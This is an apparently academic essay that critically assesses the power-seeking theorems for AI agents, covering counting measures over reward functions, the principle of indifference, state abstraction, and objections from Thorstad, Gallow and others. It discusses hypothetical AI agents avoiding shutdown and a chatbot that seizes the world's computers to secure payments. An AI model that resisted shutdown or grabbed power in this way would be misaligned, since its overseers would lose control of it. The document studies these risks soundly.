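On one account, applying a model always involves an analogy. In *Economic Models as Analogies*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2013) suggest that economists often treat a model as a case to compare with a real problem, much as a lawyer uses a precedent, and not as a general rule. Their example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If both players care only about money, theory predicts a tiny offer and an acceptance, but experiments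 give different results. A general rule would then need revising, whereas an economist who treats the model as a case can keep both it and the experiments, and decide which of them a new problem resembles more. The economist makes that decision outside the formal model.

If the theorems are cases in this sense, then applying them to a real machine still means making a comparison, but with an MDP instead of a human being. Analogy would then be impossible to remove, though this would be true of any model used as a case, not just models of power-seeking. Gilboa and colleagues are also describing how economists work, without claiming that they ought to work this way. They add that a researcher who commits in advance to an exact measure of similarity, and to a way of using it, can make predictions that others can test.

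Their remarks on equivalent descriptions are more troubling for the theorems. If someone can compare any two of a finite set of options, and the comparisons never run in a circle, their choices maximise some function. The converse also holds, so the two descriptions fit exactly the same people. Yet a reader who doubts that shoppers maximise functions may accept that their choices are consistent. The wording changes how similar the model seems to real people, even though the mathematics is the same. Similarly, a machine may seem to fit an MDP much better when the reward function is called its "goal" than when it is called a list of numbers. This is McDermott's complaint about names again, and it is a good reason not to rest an assumption on an impression of similarity alone.

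Sugden thinks of a model as an imaginary world built by its author, and he compares it to a realistic novel. The novel's events never happened, but a reader can judge whether they could have. He also discusses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which uses two kinds of coin on a chequerboard. In one version, a coin moves only if fewer than a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, yet the coins end up sharply segregated. If someone lists every feature of the chequerboard as a condition, Sugden writes, the result "is not an empirical claim at all: it is a theorem". Applying this result to real cities takes an inductive step, which depends on some significant similarity between the model and those cities.

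For Sugden, the step is safer when the model's assumptions fit what people know about real-world causes. Schelling's city is credible because there is psychological and sociological evidence that many people have at least mild preferences about their neighbours. A reader has much less evidence about an agent far more capable than any existing one. Most of what anyone knows about agents pursuing goals comes from humans and other animals, so the reader can end up relying on the comparison that the proof left out when deciding whether the model is believable. Evidence from trained systems can reduce this dependence if the systems tested are enough like the ones people worry about.

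Sugden (2023), in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, replies to a later paper by the same four economists. He doesn't mind theorists exploring concepts for their own sake, but he objects when a theorist presents a model as an explanation, calls it merely an exercise when a well-informed audience raises doubts, and then presents it as an explanation again to the next audience. Turner and colleagues don't do this, because they put their disclaimer about real superintelligent agents in the paper itself. But someone who cites the theorems as evidence of danger, and answers questions about the assumptions by saying that it's only mathematics, is doing what Sugden objects to.

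### Robustness

Other philosophers of science defend unrealistic models by pointing to results that survive changes in the assumptions. Their favourite example is the Volterra principle in ecology. Let N be the number of prey and P the number of predators, with

growth of prey = aN − bNP
growth of predators = −mP + kNP

Prey multiply at rate a and predators die at rate m, while b and k measure the effects of predators eating prey. Both populations hold steady when N = m/k and P = a/b. Now add a poison that kills both species at the same rate e, smaller than a. The prey's growth rate falls to a − e and the predators' death rate rises to m + e, so the steady levels become

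N = (m + e)/k and P = (a − e)/b

The poison leaves more prey and fewer predators. This surprising result might have held only because the two equations were so simple, so ecologists tried others, including a version in which prey can hide, and found the same result.

In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) distinguish three kinds of robustness and argue that the principle has all three. A result has parameter robustness if it holds for different numerical values, and structural robustness if it holds when the mechanisms in the model change. It has representational robustness if it holds when the system is represented differently, for instance by tracking individual animals instead of population totals.

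Theorists often replace one unrealistic assumption with another and derive much the same result. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni argue that theorists learn something by doing this when they are trying to capture a causal mechanism. Lehtinen explains in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that each time a theorist shows that some other assumption is dispensable, there is more reason to think that the core assumption produces the result. In the Volterra case, the core assumption is that predators reduce the growth of prey while prey increase the growth of predators.

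But Lehtinen grants that this support is not empirical by itself. It strengthens the link between the core assumption and the result without showing that the core assumption holds in any real sea. Evidence for that has to come from outside the models, such as from observations. Critics such as Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober have long argued that deriving a result from several models does not make the existing data support it any better. Sugden similarly says that reasoning from robustness "remains in the world of models".

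The power-seeking theorems gained some robustness of this kind when Turner and colleagues dropped the assumption of independent random rewards. That assumption therefore passes the test, whatever the reason for adopting it. Turner claims much more robustness when he remarks that no reasonable model could fail to show the tendency. Supporting that claim would require checking the alternative models, including those that divide the world into states differently. For a far-sighted agent in the candy environment, merging chocolate and the hug into a single outcome lowers the share of variants that favour waiting from two thirds to one half. The formal "at least half" result still holds after that change, but the tendency to favour waiting disappears.

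### What a stated condition adds

Defenders of the theorems can accept all of this and still claim a substantial gain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has ever formulated an acceptable rule for arguments by analogy. A shared feature supports a conclusion only if it is relevant, so a rule can't count every shared feature as support. For example, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules among swans as "is congruent with" does among line segments, but nobody would conclude that congruent lines tend to come in groups because swans of the same colour do. Deciding what is relevant takes knowledge of the particular subject. So if two people disagree about whether machines are like us in the way that matters, they have no agreed procedure for settling it.

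Anyone can test a theorem's stated condition in a given environment by checking whether the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another. A sceptic can name the premise she rejects, propose another, and work out what changes. When Zador objected that Russell's coffee robot would risk retaliation, he identified something missing from a definite model, and either of them could have added it and solved the problem again. Nobody can correct the claim that "machines are like us" in that way. So even if the theorems only move the analogy into the assumptions, people can find it there and perhaps replace it with evidence.

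The theorems can also refute a bad argument without describing any real machine. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues argue in *Economics* (2018) that economic theory can be useful by exposing weak reasoning as well as by predicting. Schelling thought that very simple models could discredit claims that begin "It stands to reason that". Suppose someone argues that a machine without a survival instinct would have no reason to avoid being switched off. The theorems describe agents without that instinct, in environments where avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. They therefore show, without comparing machines to humans, that the inference is invalid, so the removal argument succeeds completely for this purpose.

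A counterexample shows that something is possible, but not how likely it is. Anyone who wants a forecast has to check the conditions in real systems, which is much harder than checking them in a diagram of five circles. Nobody can tell whether one set of options contains a copy of another until someone has decided what the states are. If people then accept the condition because the model feels right, its exact wording will make it look better supported than the old comparison with humans, even though the evidence is much the same.

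## Which reward functions are counted, and how

Even if everyone agrees on the states, the theorems show only what most reward functions favour. Predicting what a particular machine will probably do also requires a judgement about how likely it is to have each reward function. The easiest judgement is that all of them are equally likely.

### From "most" to "probably"

Turner and colleagues proved a claim about how many variants in each orbit favour each side. The claim involves no probabilities, so no discovery about how AI systems get their goals could refute it.

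In the candy environment, a far-sighted agent waits under four of the six ways of assigning 10, 5 and 0 to the final states. If an AI is equally likely to have any of the six, it waits with probability 2/3. Now suppose its designers want it to take the candy and usually succeed, so that each of the two assignments favouring candy has a probability of, say, 45%, and each of the other four has 2.5%. The AI then waits with probability 10%. The theorem is true in both cases, because four of the six assignments still favour waiting.

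Turner and colleagues define "most" by giving each orbit the **counting measure**, which weighs a set of variants by how many it contains. They instead used a probability distribution, D, in an earlier version of the paper to represent "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". They concede in that version that designers change D by rewarding good behaviour, and that the theorems don't show whether preventing power-seeking in this way is easy or difficult.

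### How much the distribution matters

The earlier version gives a probability that looks like a forecast. In a grid of eleven squares, adapted from a standard AI textbook, the agent can stay on any square for ever, and one square represents shutdown. If each square's reward comes independently from the same continuous distribution, each square has the same chance of having the highest reward. A far-sighted agent therefore avoids shutdown with probability 10/11.

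The shape of the distribution doesn't affect this figure. Rewards could cluster near zero or near the maximum, and each square would still have one chance in eleven. But the figure depends on treating all the squares alike. In the textbook, the agent is rewarded for reaching one particular square other than the shutdown square, so an agent with that reward function certainly avoids shutdown. Someone who wanted the agent to switch itself off would put the reward on the shutdown square.

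For less patient agents, the shape of the reward distribution does matter, as the following example shows. An agent can go up to a dead end, where it stays for ever, or go right through two states and then choose between two final ones. Going right gives it more POWER at every discount rate above zero. Turner and colleagues then make high rewards more common, so that the chance of a reward below x is x² instead of x (a left-skewed distribution, with its long tail on the low side). They report that at γ = 0.12 the dead end is optimal about 91% of the time.

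The direction of this result is right, but the size can't be. Going right is worth, per step,

W = (1 − γ)R₁ + (1 − γ)γR₂ + γ² × the larger of R₃ and R₄

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards along the path and R₃ and R₄ are those of the final states. The dead end is worth its own reward, which falls below W with probability W². So the dead end is optimal with probability 1 minus the average of W². Rewards from this distribution average 2/3, so W averages at least 2/3, and the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. The dead end is therefore optimal at most 5/9 of the time, whatever the discount rate. At γ = 0.12 the figure is about 51%, compared with just under 50% for uniform rewards.

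So the skewed rewards reverse the majority, but only by a small margin. The effect is similarly small in Turner's example of two routes that are equally likely to be optimal under uniform rewards. The favoured route is optimal with probability (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20 under the skewed rewards, which never exceeds 54%.

Treating some states differently from others makes a much larger difference. If only candy ever has a positive reward and everything else has none, the agent always takes the candy. Turner and colleagues also accept this, writing that without the assumption of independent, identically distributed rewards, "sufficiently tailored distributions could make any action" optimal for most goals. The later theorems about orbits don't remove the problem, because an orbit also places each state's value in every possible position, and the counting measure weights those positions equally.

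### The principle of indifference

People who give every variant equal weight often appeal to ignorance. According to the **principle of indifference**, if we have no reason to think one possibility more likely than another, we should give them the same probability. They argue that if we know nothing about an AI's goals, we have no reason to think one arrangement of rewards more likely than another.

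The principle gives different answers depending on how we describe the possibilities. In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, the answer is 1/3. If we pick a radius and then a random point on it for the chord's midpoint, the answer is 1/2. If we pick the midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is 1/4. Each method spreads probability evenly over a different set of possibilities, and the phrase "a random chord" doesn't specify which set to use.

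The result also depends on how we describe the agent's goals. In the candy environment, if each final state has its own value, two thirds of the variants favour waiting. If the agent instead cares only about sweetness and company, and gives each a single value, candy and chocolate are always worth the same. A far-sighted agent that values sweetness more does equally well by taking the candy or waiting for the chocolate, while one that values company more has to wait for the hug. Waiting is therefore strictly better in every variant that isn't tied. If the agent cares only about whether it ends up with candy or something else, half of the variants favour waiting. We could be equally ignorant about the agent under all three descriptions.

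The philosopher John Norton draws a more radical conclusion from such cases. He thinks the principle is sound and that the mistake is to represent complete ignorance by probabilities at all. Someone who knows nothing about three outcomes has no more reason to expect "the first or the second" than to expect "the third". But a probability distribution that treats the three outcomes equally makes "the first or the second" twice as likely as "the third". On Norton's view, someone who knows nothing about an AI's goals isn't entitled to put the odds of its waiting at two to one.

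The theorems start from a real symmetry in the agent's environment, since exchanging candy with chocolate leaves the structure of the far-sighted agent's options intact. Defenders of equal counting might compare this to the symmetry of a die, which is our reason for giving each face the same probability. But a die's symmetry affects how it lands, and anyone can check the odds by rolling it. We can use the environment's symmetry to work out what the agent can reach, but not to learn anything about the process that gave the agent its goal.

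### Goals that depend on features

Few designers would choose a separate reward for every state, and in an environment with a trillion states none could. They reward things they can observe, such as points in a game or the position of a robot's hand, and most rearrangements of such a reward function would look like noise. Turner has therefore asked what happens when the reward depends only on certain **features** of a state.

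In one of his examples, restricting the goals makes the tendency stronger. An agent starts between two areas. The left area has two resting places, both marked with a triangle, and the right area has three, marked with circles and stars. If every place can have its own reward, the proved bound guarantees only that at least half of the variants without ties favour going right. If the reward depends on shape alone, there are three numbers to rearrange. The triangle has the highest number in a third of the arrangements, so at least two thirds favour going right.

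The outcome is less predictable when the features are coordinates. Suppose a state with coordinates x and y has the reward ax + by, so only a and b vary between reward functions. In one small grid, an agent that goes up can reach only the point (0, 1), while an agent that goes right can reach (1, 0) and other points. Whenever going up is strictly best, swapping a and b makes going right strictly best, so the usual argument works in this grid.

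In another grid, going left ends at feature values (−1, −1) and going right ends at (1, 1). If a goal gives the two features weights a and b, a far-sighted agent gets −a − b on the left and a + b on the right. Swapping a and b changes neither total, so an agent goes left under every variant if both weights are negative, and right if both are positive. Although the two sides look like mirror images, no swap of features turns a goal that favours one side into a goal that favours the other, so the theorems imply nothing about this choice.

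The argument also works when only some reward functions are plausible, as long as the swap turns every plausible function that favours the smaller side into another plausible function. Turner thinks that the methods people use to specify objectives are flexible enough to meet this condition in the relevant cases. He does not survey those methods, so this is currently a judgement about engineering practice, though it could be checked.

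The video game StarCraft II shows why the condition needs checking. Suppose an agent's reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end of the game. If any weight is positive and the training works well, the agent learns to gather that resource, which it can't do if it loses early. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away and has no reason to avoid losing. Rearranging the weights among the resources never makes a negative weight positive, so whether the agent has a reason to survive depends on the signs the designers choose. Hardly anyone would train an agent to end the game with nothing, so we can predict its behaviour well without counting reward functions.

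Widening the set of goals can also make the tendency disappear. In the theorems, reward functions assign numbers to states, so an agent can't care about its own actions except through the states they lead to. Suppose instead that a goal can be a ranking of complete records of what the agent did and saw. The agent first chooses whether to survive or die, then twice presses one of two buttons. After death the buttons have no effect, but the record still lists the presses. There are four possible records of survival and four of death, so rankings that put death first are as common as rankings that put survival first.

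If the goals ignore the presses and rank only what the agent sees, there is one record of death and still four of survival, provided that each press has a visible effect while the agent is alive. Survival then comes first in four fifths of rankings. Survival also keeps its lead when actions count if the model makes the natural assumption that a switched-off agent doesn't press any buttons. But goals about actions aren't strange in themselves. A rule against lying, for example, is about what an agent does as well as the state of the world afterwards.

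### Giving simple goals more weight

Another way to make the count more realistic is to keep all the reward functions but give simpler ones more weight. An AI seems more likely to want to win the game than to want outcomes that score well in a long table of random numbers. One standard method measures a reward function's simplicity by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it, and halves the function's weight for every extra bit.

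This breaks the equality within an orbit, because most rearrangements of a simple function are complicated. How much it changes the conclusion depends on how easy shutdown is to describe. Take reward functions that give 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest, in an environment with shutdown and a million other states. Suppose it takes 20 bits to pick out any of the other states, but only 5 bits to pick out shutdown, because shutdown is a distinctive event. The goal of shutting down then has 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times the weight of any other single goal, but the million other goals together still have about thirty times the weight of the shutdown goal.

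So a preference for simplicity can greatly shrink the majority without overturning it. More generally, if each variant that favours the smaller side has n separate counterparts that favour the larger side, and each counterpart is at most c bits more complicated, then by the swap argument the larger side has at least n/2ᶜ times the weight of the smaller one. In the example, n is a million and c is 15. If the two sides had only two or three outcomes each, a difference of a couple of bits could cancel or reverse the advantage.

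Simplicity also depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in word for shutdown makes the goal of shutting down very short, and another language might do the same for "acquire as much as possible". Choosing a language raises Bertrand's problem again, unless evidence about real training shows which goals a learning system acquires easily. That evidence would then support the weights on reward functions, and the appeal to simplicity would summarize it.

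### An agent and its rearranged values

Thorstad raises a more basic objection in his 2026 paper. He asks why the variants of an agent's values should tell us anything about the agent. His example uses an environment from the 2021 paper in which an agent can shut itself down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Once it has entered a room it can't leave. The agent in his example values the eight states at

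(3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1)

where the first number is for shutdown, the second for the starting state, the next three for the left room and the last three for the right room. This agent shuts itself down. Exchanging the 3 with the last 1 would send it into the right room, and exchanging the 3 with the first 2 would send it into the left. There are 1,680 different ways of arranging these eight numbers, and shutdown is strictly best for a far-sighted agent in 321 of them, or about 19%.

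None of this affects what the agent does, since it acts on the values it has. Thorstad therefore suggests that the variants are meant to show how easily the agent could have turned out differently. If most variants avoid shutdown, then an agent that seeks shutdown was lucky, and we should expect many agents from similar training to avoid it.

He tests this reading on himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The only other arrangement swaps these numbers, but he doesn't think he could easily have had those values with different parents or genes. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. Of the 24 ways to arrange the four numbers, 18 make some crime the best choice. With nine crimes instead of three, nine tenths of the arrangements would, but listing more possible crimes doesn't make a person more likely to be a criminal.

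This is a good objection to reading the counting measure as a probability. It doesn't affect the theorems, which are about the variants, not about luck. The example of the old lady, if used as evidence about machines, is an argument from human beings. Thorstad's values are stable under changes of upbringing because people share much of their biology and culture. LeCun and Zador's point that machines didn't evolve to dominate others also applies here, since machines didn't evolve to care about others either.

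Thorstad does offer evidence that isn't about humans. He cites studies which find that language models understand moral questions well. He also describes asking GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the idea that a capable system would take a badly worded goal literally. It is weaker evidence about the system's values, because a model can answer a hypothetical question correctly and still act differently when it has a task to finish.

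### Whether small mistakes lead to bad variants

Defenders of the theorems can answer Thorstad without claiming that all variants are equally likely. Designers do try to specify a good reward function, they can say, but a good one may be hard to hit, and a small mistake may land on a variant that favours power. Turner and colleagues point out that people have found it difficult to avoid misspecified rewards in any but trivial tasks. They also cite a mathematical result about near misses. If the reward that designers specify is within ε of the one they intended at every state, then a policy that is optimal for the specified reward loses at most

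2ε/(1 − γ)

in total, as measured by the intended reward. They treat this as a weak guarantee, because the bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

But the total reward available grows at the same rate. Multiplying the bound by 1 − γ gives the loss per step, which is at most 2ε however patient the agent is. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no state's reward is wrong by more than 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.02 per step. In Thorstad's example, errors smaller than one half at each state can't stop a far-sighted agent from choosing shutdown, because shutdown would still be worth more than 2.5 and everything else less than 2.5. To turn his agent into the one that enters the right room, the designers would have to be wrong by 2 at both of the states they mix up. So small mistakes don't lead to bad variants if "small" means slightly wrong everywhere.

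In real mistakes, however, the reward is often right almost everywhere but badly wrong in a few places. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible and learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Its reward was correct in ordinary situations but very high in one the designers hadn't thought of. Russell's remark about the colour of the sky concerns the same kind of mistake.

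For mistakes of this kind, the number of bad outcomes can matter after all. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful outcomes, and for each one there is a chance of 1 in 1,000 that the designers accidentally value it above shutdown. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and a single accident is enough, because an optimal agent looks for the highest value wherever it is. No one has assumed here that the designers choose at random. They are right about each outcome 99.9% of the time.

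Thorstad would presumably deny that the accidents are independent. Someone who understands why robbery is wrong doesn't have to learn separately about blackmail, so adding blackmail to the list hardly raises the risk that they will go wrong somewhere. If an AI learns general concepts in this way, its mistakes will tend to occur together or not at all, and a long list of harmful outcomes won't add much risk. The length of the list will matter a great deal if the AI instead learns thousands of separate associations. So the disagreement about counting is partly about how training generalises, which people can investigate by experiment.

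The tomato agent also shows that mistakes have a pattern. Its goal was closely related to its designers' goal and matched it in normal conditions. Thorstad's other examples are similar. An agent trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys for their own sake, and an agent trained to harvest trees cut them down too fast when they became scarce. In each case the agent pursued something that had accompanied success in training, not a random rearrangement of the intended values. These cases therefore show that wrong goals are common, but they don't support equal weights.

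Turner and colleagues have a better argument that doesn't rely on mistakes. They ask the reader to imagine rewarding an agent every time it cleans a room, makes coffee or creates a vaccine for a deadly virus. A deactivated agent can't earn any of these rewards, so avoiding deactivation seems optimal for all of them. This argument depends on the kinds of jobs people want done, and the tendency to avoid deactivation would hold for those jobs even if most conceivable reward functions favoured shutdown.

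Three examples aren't a survey, and the wording "every time" matters. An agent rewarded for each cup of coffee always has a reason to carry on, but one rewarded only for delivering a single cup has no reason to avoid deactivation after that. To turn the argument into a measurement, someone would have to collect the objectives people give to AI systems and count how many are open-ended.

### Desires drawn at random

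Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, takes the opposite approach to Thorstad. He grants that an AI's desires are a random draw and asks how much would follow. His agent is a superintelligence called Sia. He represents her desires by a function that assigns a number to each way the world could be, for all she knows, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy her desires better. He then places a probability distribution over all such functions and works out which act Sia would probably choose in a given decision if she were perfectly rational.

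Gallow says that Sia has a bias towards an act on a menu of n acts if the probability that she chooses it is greater than 1/n. This is a weak condition, since with ten acts on the menu, an 11% chance would be enough, and Sia would still have an 89% chance of doing something else.

Gallow finds that Sia tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, choices that don't change her desires, and choices that give her more choices later. The last bias is close to the theorems' result about keeping options open. But he finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology and resources. For each of them, he says, we shouldn't give better than even odds that Sia will pursue it.

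A small calculation shows how random desires can produce a bias, and how slight it may be. Suppose the value of each world is a random number between 0 and 1. One act leads to a particular world for certain, and each of two other acts leads to one of two worlds with equal chances. A gamble's value is the average of two random numbers, so it tends to lie nearer the middle. The certain act's value is more often extreme, so it is the best of the three with probability 23/60, or 38%, instead of 33%, and the worst equally often.

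Gallow lets Sia's desires cover worlds in which she is dead, so survival gets no bias of its own. In an online discussion, he explained that people can want to die or never to have been born, and that he assumes Sia could too. If she faces a single choice that settles everything, and she lives under one act and dies under the other, random desires favour neither. Survival gains an advantage only when it leads to further choices. On desire preservation, he said only that Sia is "somewhat more likely" not to want her desires changed.

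The two models with random goals largely agree about the mathematics. In the candy environment, both make waiting more likely than not, because waiting leaves a further choice. They differ mainly in the decisions they consider. Turner and colleagues study environments where one action leaves many more final outcomes open than another, and the share of goals that favour the first action can approach 1. Gallow asks what holds across decisions in general, and he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions a superintelligence might face. He concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

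Gallow takes the idea of random desires from Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an intelligent agent could have any desires. Yudkowsky imagines a map of all possible minds on which humans occupy a tiny circle, and he uses it to argue against assuming that machines will be like us. Both are claims about what is possible, and neither shows how likely each possibility is. Gallow says it is fair to worry that a machine trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have any other particular desire, but he sets this concern aside to see where the argument leads.

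Equal counting is therefore an odd case when we ask whether the analogy has moved into the modelling choices, because nobody defends it by comparison with a familiar agent whose desires arose at random. People adopt it partly to avoid assuming that machines resemble us. But avoiding that assumption doesn't justify equal weights, and neither does ignorance, since the weights depend on how the possibilities are described. Equal counting is a guess when used as the basis for a forecast. Evidence about the goals that training tends to produce could replace it, but even the later theorem that considers only goals compatible with an agent's training treats those goals as equally likely.

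## What counts as a state, and when the symmetry holds

A reward function assigns a number to every state, so a modeller must decide what the states are before counting reward functions. In the candy environment, that decision can reverse the result. Suppose the agent can choose from ten flavours of candy, and the modeller treats each flavour as a separate state. There are then twelve final states: ten candies, the chocolate and the hug. If all the values differ, each final state has the highest value equally often, so a far-sighted agent takes a candy at once in ten out of twelve variants. With the original three final states, it waits in two out of three variants. Merging the chocolate and the hug into one state lowers that share to one in two.

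The bowl, the chocolate and the friend are the same in all three drawings. If a drawing has m circles for the candy and n for the outcomes of waiting, a far-sighted agent waits in n/(m + n) of the variants. The theorems are true for every m and n, so they can't be used to choose between the drawings.

### Splitting and merging states

**State abstraction** is the decision about which differences in the world count as different states in the model. The definition of an MDP mainly limits which states a modeller can merge. What happens next can depend only on the current state and the action, so a modeller can't merge "wait" with the candy. If they were merged, whether the agent could go on to the chocolate would depend on a difference that the model leaves out. The chocolate and the hug can be merged because nothing happens after either. A modeller can always add detail, however trivial, as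 long as the model also includes the rules by which that detail changes.

Some added detail doesn't change the share of variants in which the agent waits. Suppose the agent can leave a lamp on or off wherever it ends up. Each final state becomes two, so there are two candy states and four others, and the share is still two thirds. It changes only if the modeller divides one side more finely than the other.

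Adding detail to the states also has no effect if the agent's goals ignore it. If each reward function assigns the same value to all ten flavours, only three values matter to a far-sighted agent, and rearranging those three gives two thirds again. So choosing the states partly means choosing which goals to count, which is easy to miss because the number of states a thing has sounds like a plain fact about it.

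### A blog that no one reads

Turner's 2021 post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* opens by quoting a commenter, ofer, whose example shows how a seemingly harmless detail can change a model's results. A student writes about every action they take in a blog that no one reads, and a modeller includes the blog's text in the state. Different sequences of actions leave different blogs, so they can never lead to the same state. If the agent has the same number of actions at every step, the diagram becomes a tree that branches the same way everywhere. Every state then has the same range of futures and, if rewards are random and independent, the same POWER.

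The candy environment is a small example of this. Suppose the agent has two buttons and presses twice, and the state includes a log of its presses. The first press either takes the candy or waits. After waiting, the second press chooses between the chocolate and the hug. After the candy, the second press changes only the log. There are now two final states with candy and two without, so a far-sighted agent waits in only half of the variants. With uniform rewards, the candy's POWER rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the same as at "wait". Goals about button presses had the same effect on the choice between survival and death, but here the presses are part of the state.

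Turner agreed that a log can do this. In an exchange with ofer, he pointed out that the original goals would be unusual in the new model because they ignore the log. If we keep only those goals, both candy states always have the same value and the agent waits in two thirds of the variants, as before. He also objected that the log works by magic, since it keeps recording the agent's choices after the agent has been blown up. A security camera would film the wreck, but the agent's choices could no longer affect the film.

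In reply, ofer said that the log needn't be a separate object. If the laws of a world are deterministic and reversible, a complete description of the present usually implies every past action. But ofer accepted that the tree is never regular if the agent can lose its ability to influence the environment, and that POWER will then generally correlate with keeping that ability. They still disagreed about how many real problems are like this.

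### Reading the states off the machine

In the 2021 post, Turner argues that the theorems don't depend on subjective modelling choices, though he had once thought they did. When engineers train a policy, they have to decide what information it receives, such as the pixels of a game screen, and which outputs count as actions. Turner calls these decisions the state and action encodings. If what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees now and what it does, the encodings and the workings of the environment determine the whole model.

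Turner tests this on Pac-Man. A critic might say that the game-over screen after a collision with the red ghost is secretly "5 googolplex" different states. Turner accepts that most reward functions would then make it optimal to die at once, because dying would offer so many choices. But anyone can check what the program feeds into the policy. He calls the critic's claim "both falsifiable and false" in the original and in the version on his website, *MDPs are not subjective*.

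Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, agreed with the conclusion but not with the reasons. He replied that the choice of interface between agent and world is subjective, but that the world determines the rest once someone has made that choice. Pac-Man could have just three states (the start, the red ghost and living happily ever after), and going right would then keep no more options open than going left. Shimi thought practical needs rule out the extremes, because an agent that sees only three states can't play well and a model that records endless trivia is hard to use. He expected the models in between to agree about power-seeking, but gave no proof.

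Shimi also worried that people would have to run optimal policies to find out how many states there are, which could be dangerous. Turner answered that someone who knows the encodings and the dynamics can work out the model without running anything. He said the interface depends on the architecture people use, which is an empirical question.

For a system that already exists, this is a good answer. Anyone with access to the program can check whether the input includes the score or a clock, and can work out which final screens the agent can reach after each move. They don't need to compare the system with a familiar agent. But they learn only how many differences a reward function could depend on, and the reward that engineers use may depend on almost none of them.

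The Pac-Man example also leaves out the possibility of someone unplugging the computer. Turner sets aside the chance that the computer running the game will break down, because he doesn't think it worth modelling, and pulling the plug is the same kind of event. The policy gets an input when a ghost catches Pac-Man, but it gets none when it isn't running. So if we read the states off the machine, being caught by a ghost is a state and being unplugged isn't, even though the worry about shutdown is about being unplugged. A modeller who wants to include unplugging has to add it, and the encoding doesn't determine whether to add one state or many. In the same discussion, ofer asked what the rules for the next state should be when the computer running the agent is down, and left the question open.

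To apply the theorems to a machine that nobody has built, Turner suggests starting with the environment, considering the encodings that engineers might choose, giving each one a distribution over the reward functions they might use with it, and seeing what the theorems predict. He says that, given our beliefs about all this, the prediction has "no subjective degrees of freedom". That is true of the calculation, but two people with different beliefs about future architectures will get different answers, and neither can inspect the machine. They could base their beliefs on the systems that engineers build now, which would be indirect evidence. If they rely instead on a feeling for what any capable agent must notice, they are using the analogy to choose the list of states. Turner finds it plausible that the choice of encoding won't change the predictions much in practice, but says that he isn't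 yet claiming it.

### A chatbot that sells things

In the discussion under *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, ofer proposed the example of a chatbot that works as a salesperson. Its state is all the text that it and the customer have written so far. A log of past actions is not a contrived addition here, because the chatbot's own messages are part of its input. If the log also includes messages that the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the window, POWER is the same in every state.

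Turner agreed, and concluded that no behaviour is useful for most goals in this environment, because nothing that happens to the customer can expand or restrict the chatbot's ability to write. But ofer thought that a sufficiently capable chatbot might still have reason to take control. Suppose the state records the position of every atom on Earth, the chatbot's reward is the money it receives, and some message would set off a process that takes over most of the world's computers to secure the payments. An optimal policy would then send that message or do something at least as profitable.

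Turner replied that this shows what one reward function favours, not what most favour. If each sequence of messages leads to a different arrangement of atoms, the diagram is a regular tree, and a random reward function is not especially likely to favour the branches where the chatbot takes over. This didn't persuade ofer, who saw no reason to expect an AI's reward function to be drawn uniformly from all possible ones and thought simpler functions should count for more.

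Each of them is right about his or her own question, and together their answers limit what the theorems can be used for. When we count reward functions in a very detailed model of the world, we may find no tendency, even though a system that maximises money has a strong incentive to take control in that same model. So a regular tree is no evidence that a machine is safe. And if a large majority of reward functions favour survival in a coarser model, we still need to know whether the goals people give machines depend on the differences that model records.

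### Dreamland

Thorstad builds a similar problem into the environment. He takes the environment with two rooms and a shutdown state, and replaces the shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. The states stand for harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep.

If the agent can also stay where it is, three such states are enough to match everything it can do in either room. With more than three, the agent can do everything in Dreamland that it can do in either room, and more. By Proposition 6.9, most reward functions then make entering Dreamland at least as good as entering either room, at every discount rate. For a far-sighted agent, adding states to Dreamland can make this majority as large as we like. Together, the two rooms contain four states that the agent can keep visiting.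 If Dreamland has a hundred such states and all 104 values differ, the highest value is in Dreamland in about 96% of the variants, and the agent goes there in at least that many.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then providing a Dreamland and teaching machines about it would be an easy remedy for the danger they describe. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see through the trick and value all the sheep-counting states about equally. In that case, adding states doesn't make an outcome more attractive, and there is little reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown just because it is a single state.

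Turner's remarks about Pac-Man suggest how he might reply. He accepts that optimal policies would tend to die if death offered enough distinct states, so he could accept the Dreamland result as mathematics but say that it doesn't describe the agents people build, because nobody rewards a machine according to which sheep it is counting. A robot rewarded for making coffee gets no reward in Dreamland, so it has the same reason to stay out as to avoid being switched off. That prediction is sound, but it depends on the rewards people use and not on a count of all reward functions, so Thorstad is right about the counting argument.

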